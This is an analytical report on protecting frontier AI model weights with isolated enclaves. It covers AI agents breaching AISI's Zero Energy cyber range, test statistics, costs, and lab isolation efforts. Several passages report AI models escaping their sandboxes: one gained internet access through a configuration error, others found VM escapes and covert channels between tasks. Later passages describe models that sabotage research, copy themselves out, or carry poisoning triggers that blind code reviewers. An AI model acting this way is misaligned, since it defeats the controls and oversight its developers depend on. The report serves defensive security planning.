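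These first ranges contain deliberate weaknesses, so they measure the attacker's skill more than the strength of any boundary. Zero Energy is closer to a test of defences. It has stronger security controls and no planted route in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

The Zero Energy cyber range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, which makes it a fair stand-in for an AI laboratory. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate Windows login systems, one each for the corporate network, management and research. The range has a dedicated workstation for administrators, and its internal traffic is signed or encrypted. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

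The agents began with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, may refer to the fastest run. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours. It completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

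The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The same model nearly completes the whole attack on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The difference suggests that stronger defences stop some capable attackers, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

The results have important limits. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was watching for intruders. A Windows feature that protects stored logins was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. A real network would also have more users, cloud services and forgotten old machines, which could make an attack easier or harder.

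For a weight enclave, the test's most important limitation is that the range's router was misconfigured. The mistake let the agents make connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could contact protected services without first taking over the machines at the edge. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well correctly configured network segmentation works. It does show that separate login systems and hardened machines were not enough once an attacker could reach them. It is also a little discouraging that specialists reviewed this small, purpose-built network and missed the mistake.

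Two other tests used real systems. In one, AISI had AI models look for weaknesses in a staging version of its cloud platform, and a model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. The route combined five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and monitoring flagged some of the activity. Because AISI could fix the problem, the test is also a good example of how a laboratory could check its own boundary.

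Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers attacks on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenges did not test whole networks, but a boundary depends on firewalls, gateways and package services that may have similar flaws.

### Testing a boundary by itself

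None of these tests compares the same network with and without its inner boundary, so they can't show how much the boundary contributed. AI agents make such a comparison affordable. A laboratory could build two copies of a simulated research network, put an enclave around the weights in one, and have the same agent attack both.

If the enclave cut the agent's success rate from 80% to 40%, about 23 runs on each copy would have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. At $168 a run, the tokens for all 46 runs would cost about $7,700. Building a realistic network would cost far more, but the laboratory could reuse it. Testing a third copy, with an enclave that relied on the company's ordinary logins, would show how much the separate access list reduced the agent's success rate.

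The restrictions on the attacker would matter as much as the number of test runs. A microsegmentation vendor could get an impressive result by forbidding the attacker to steal an administrator's login or attack the system that sets the traffic rules. Real intruders do both, so readers should check any vendor's test for these restrictions before relying on it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a laboratory tests its enclave *n* times and nobody gets through. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. If *p* were any higher, at least one attempt would probably have succeeded. The bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

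| Tests with no crossing | 95% upper bound on the crossing rate | Approximation, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A laboratory with three clean annual tests can rule out very little. It would need about 300 clean tests to show that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. Even at a 1% success rate, ten real attempts would have almost a 10% chance of at least one succeeding.

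Tests are also less independent than the formula requires. A team that tries the same ideas 30 times may learn no more than it did from the first few attempts.

The bound also applies only to attackers like the ones in the test. On the Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol made no crossings, while GPT-6.2 Astra got through every time. By the same arithmetic, Astra's true success rate on that network is probably at least 78%. If only Sol had been tested, more runs would have made the network look safer.

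Results from tests with AI attackers go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. Later models beat that trend. A laboratory should repeat its tests whenever a much stronger model appears.

### When three layers fail together

A laboratory might hope to compensate for uncertainty about each layer of defense by using several. If an intruder has a 10% chance of defeating each of three independent layers, the chance of defeating all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

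If the traffic rules, the access checks and the egress limit all accept administrators from the company's central login system, an intruder who controls that system can switch off all three. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this, which is a guess, and each layer's total failure rate is still 10%. Each layer then fails 5.3% of the time when the login system is safe, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10.

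The chance that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5.0%. That is 50 times the figure for independent layers, even though each layer fails as often as before when tested alone. Even with a shared-failure rate of 1%, the chance would be about 1.1%.

Separate administration matters more than adding another product. A fourth layer with its own administrators and the same 10% failure rate would cut the 5.0% to 0.5%, while one that trusted the same login system would barely change it.

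The 5% guess may also be too favorable to the defender. CISA's teams took over the main Windows login system in all three of their tests, and an intruder who controls that system defeats all three layers in this example at once.

### Criminals, routine state operations and top-priority ones

The evidence is most encouraging for defence against criminal groups. CISA's teams had about as much time as RAND expects such a group to have, and mostly relied on weaknesses common in large organisations. They would probably have taken over a typical research network. But a separate login, a second factor or the lack of a network route stopped them at several inner boundaries, at least for a while. An enclave with all three would have a good chance of stopping a similar team.

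AI could soon make this judgement out of date. The $1 million budget that RAND assigns to a criminal group would pay for almost 6,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. The public version of that model has safeguards, but users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which were four to seven months behind the best closed models on AISI's hacking tests. If that gap holds, criminals could have similar abilities by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

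Lack of time helped protect the targets in two of CISA's tests, but it would protect them less against a state, whose routine operations have more time than CISA's teams did. A laboratory should expect such an attacker to reach the enclave's boundary and keep trying. If each operation had a 5% chance of crossing, ten independent operations would have about a 40% chance of at least one success. The boundary is still worth having, mainly because it gives defenders more chances to notice the intruder while an egress limit slows the theft.

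No published test comes close to the scale of a state's highest-priority operation, so a laboratory can't use a clean record against weaker attackers to put an upper limit on how often such an operation would succeed. It can still use these tests to reject bad designs, because a boundary that falls to a $168 run would very likely fall to a state's operation too.

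## What the design costs and which threats it leaves

Even a boundary that passes every test slows some research and protects only what is behind it. The burdens fall into six categories, and laboratories have published almost no measurements of them.

| Cost | Where it comes from | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approvals | A second person has to authorise some requests | None |
| Slower debugging | Code needs testing and a signature before it runs next to the weights | None |
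| Duplicated services | The enclave needs its own package store, secrets store and so on | None |
| Moving data and checkpoints | Bulk transfers travel on encrypted drives | None for a working enclave |
| Engineering time | Staff have to build and maintain all of this | About 150 engineers at Anthropic, for a broader security effort |
| Limits on training across sites | Each enclave stays in one building | None |

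If a team makes 40 requests a day and each takes five minutes to check, its approvers spend 3 hours and 20 minutes a day on them. The researchers may lose more time, because experiments often build on one another. If an investigation has ten steps and each waits half an hour for approval, it takes five hours longer.

Debugging delays are probably worse for the people they affect. An engineer who tries 30 small changes in a day and waits ten minutes each time for testing and signing would also lose five hours. The engineer could instead debug outside the enclave, on a small unprotected model with the same design, and send in only the finished code. But some faults, such as a job running out of memory on 10,000 accelerators, appear only at full scale.

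The main burden of duplicating services is maintenance. A laboratory with separate enclaves for training and serving could have 14 extra copies to maintain if each enclave ran its own version of the seven shared services described earlier.

The limit on training across sites would hardly affect a laboratory that trains in a single building, but one that spreads a run over several buildings might have to give up its largest runs. Thiergart and colleagues have asked for evidence on whether long-distance links with several encryption devices in a row could be safe enough to replace drives.

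The only guide to the engineering time needed is the security effort that Anthropic began in April 2026. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers, moved some researchers from training to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, they did about 38 person-years of work. An enclave alone might need much less, because the effort also covered reliability and privacy.

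### Paused training runs

OpenAI has published the best figures on disruption, which come from isolating its AI agents after the July 2026 incident. That work involves similar engineering to building a weight enclave.

On 18 August, OpenAI reported that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored inference. OpenAI said the controls that kept many Astra jobs on hold included stronger protection and encryption for the weights.

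Network isolation caused only part of this delay. The largest run was also on hold until there was more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), on 20 July the company shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions, and the computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August it restricted Astra to more secure environments. Over the following week, the share of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

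These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs before the restrictions, and that the total in use fell by only about 2%. So the restrictions left few GPUs idle, but they delayed work on the model OpenAI had most reason to study. A laboratory that put only its strongest models in an enclave might see the same shift to other work. However, the figures cover a single week and don't show how useful the replacement work was.

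A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had resumed by 24 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes new offline environments for training and evaluation. The company had its strongest models attack the boundaries, and they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

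Anthropic also had delays. After its July disclosures, it paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a system to catch escape attempts. Some of those environments were still on hold at the end of August.

These pauses are partly an argument for building boundaries early. A control that prevents an incident also prevents the shutdown that comes after it.

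### Anthropic's isolated-network project

Anthropic has tried to find out how isolation would affect productivity before committing to it. This was one aim of a February plan for a "mock secure research environment", which appears in *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's safety targets. The environment would be a very small copy of Anthropic's main workflows on isolated networks, with physical security to match and a few permitted remote connections, which Anthropic calls "green lines".

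Another candidate was a system in which everyone, including researchers and the people who train models, would use an interface and never handle raw weights. That is close to the narrowest kind of enclave. In April, Anthropic chose two other projects instead, the isolated network and inference verification.

In May, the company postponed the first phase, an inventory of components with an early estimate of costs and timelines, from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for its general security improvements. It also said early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

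The October update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is more positive. The company had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test how much they would reduce productivity. It had looked into the systems that would take longest to change for air-gapped work, listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It had mostly left physical security aside in favour of other work.

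Anthropic has not published the results of the productivity tests, which would be more useful than any of the estimates above. It also has not said whether the results changed its view of the next two years. Its plan to soon run inference in isolated environments does not settle the question, because a finished model needs far fewer outside connections than a research team does.

The SL5 Task Force, the industry group that produced the SL5 draft, thinks the difficulty is a reason to start now. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Shielded buildings, suitable accelerators and thoroughly vetted staff take years to get, so a laboratory can't add them in an emergency. IFP, a US think tank, similarly argues that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would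 still be years from being able to do it.

The two positions are compatible on dates, since Anthropic's doubt covered the period up to about May 2028. But AI may advance faster than construction. The draft's main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. A laboratory that starts preparing today may still be late, which makes an enclave more useful in the meantime.

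Some preparation is inexpensive. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short online post addressed to laboratories' security chiefs, suggests laying extra network cables before anyone needs them. A laboratory could also record, with employees' consent, which websites they rely on and arrange offline replacements. It could let researchers try an early version of a secure route to the weights and redesign it in response to their complaints, while keeping the old route available. The trial adds no protection while the old route remains open, but a laboratory that waits for a crisis will have to impose whatever it can build quickly, with drawbacks like those OpenAI experienced over the summer.

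### Ideas small enough to say aloud

An enclave protects files that are hard to move, but the research network also holds algorithmic insights, many of them tiny. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that even the attention mechanism, the idea behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Larger insights are still small compared with weights. A custom training system of 50,000 lines of code is about 2 MB and would pass through a 100 kB per second egress limit in 20 seconds.

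These ideas are valuable. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief can use a stolen model at once, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. However, using the method requires accelerators, data and engineers, so a criminal group would gain much less from it than a rival state would.

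Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. The experts they consulted were most worried about human spying, which includes employees who reveal too much at conferences or in casual conversation. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, wrong settings, former employees and tampered outside software. Internal AI tools are a newer risk, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show someone material they aren't supposed to see. An enclave helps only a little against these threats, mainly by protecting the weights, which can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

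Protecting insights properly would disrupt far more people than an enclave does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the measures at each of their five levels:

- Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice.
- Level 3 divides sensitive research into formal compartments and bans personal devices for AI research. Staff would start to notice the constraints.
- Level 4 bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, limits remote work to approved places and imposes strict travel rules.
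- Level 5 ends remote work on the protected insights and includes living quarters on site. Nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, which is awkward in a field where researchers often combine ideas.

The experts disagreed sharply about the costlier measures. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was necessary and would be expensive, but they differed on whether a particular laboratory's ideas were worth the expense. In February, Anthropic considered a project to identify its most valuable algorithmic secrets and protect them better, but didn't choose it in April.

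### Threats that use permitted routes

Distillation uses the model's answers, which the enclave has to let out. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists distillation among the attacks specific to AI. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect because they can be used for distillation. A company that sells access to its model has to fight distillation at the customer interface, for instance by detecting fraudulent accounts.

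An enclave reduces the number of insiders who can reach the weights, and an egress limit restricts how much each can take. Neither stops a researcher with permission to train a model from sabotaging it. The SL5 draft therefore grades jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with basic checks at the bottom and interviews with the candidate and their references at the top. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can get to government clearances, but they aren't sure it would be enough without a government's help. They also treat an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as an insider, though the first version of the draft has no measures specifically for that threat.

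Harmful material can also come in through approved channels. An attacker might plant text on the web that trains a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that poisoned data could make a released model reveal its developer's insights. An egress limit does not stop these attacks, because the damage happens inside the enclave or the leak is only a few sentences long.

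Signed code has a similar weakness if an AI model helps review it, because an attacker can write code to mislead that model. Thiergart and colleagues worry about attacks on software and training data at the same time. For example, poisoned data could cause the reviewing model to miss a particular kind of malicious code, which would then enter the enclave with a valid signature.

### Enclave, restricted network or air gap

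A laboratory can build an enclave and leave the research network alone, restrict the research network as well, or disconnect everything.

| | Enclave only | Enclave and restricted research network | Full air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Much harder | Harder still, because intruders have fewer ways to reach the boundary | Hardest, if the buildings and staff are secure too |
| Theft of ideas and code | Little protection | Some protection | Strong protection, except for what people remember |
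| Distillation | No protection | No protection | Protection only for models that outsiders can't use |
| Insiders | Fewer can reach the weights | Fewer can reach sensitive code as well | Depends on vetting and compartments |
| Harmful code and data | Screening at the enclave | Screening at both boundaries | Screening of everything that enters |
| People disrupted | Mainly those who train models or study their weights | Most researchers | Everyone |

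The argument for an enclave alone is that it gives the most protection for each person it inconveniences. It guards the weights, which a thief could use immediately, while most staff keep internet access, their usual tools and the freedom to work from home. But an intruder in the open research network can spend months looking for a mistake in the enclave's boundary.

Restricting the research network limits what that intruder can use. Researchers could browse the web on a separate machine, install only reviewed packages and run agents' code offline. The intruders at LastPass and Cloudflare both learned from source code on ordinary internal systems, so stricter rules on those systems would protect the weights as well as the code. OpenAI's figures suggest that much research can continue under such restrictions, but its September error shows that a wrong setting can easily undo them.

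The argument for a full air gap is that protecting only the weights is not enough, because a state that steals a laboratory's methods can train its own models, including the next generation. This risk grows as AI does more of the research, because the plans, code and results it produces would all be on the research network.

An isolated network doesn't stop employees from changing jobs and taking ideas with them. Intelligence agencies have the same problem and still find isolated networks worthwhile, since a departing employee remembers much less than a thief can copy. Researchers who depend on AI tools could still use them, because an AI laboratory can run its own models inside the air gap. The loss of openness is a harder problem, because secrecy that keeps spies out also makes it difficult for outsiders to check how safely the laboratory is working.

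Even a laboratory that moved all its research offline would still need a weight enclave for the commercial models it serves from connected machines.
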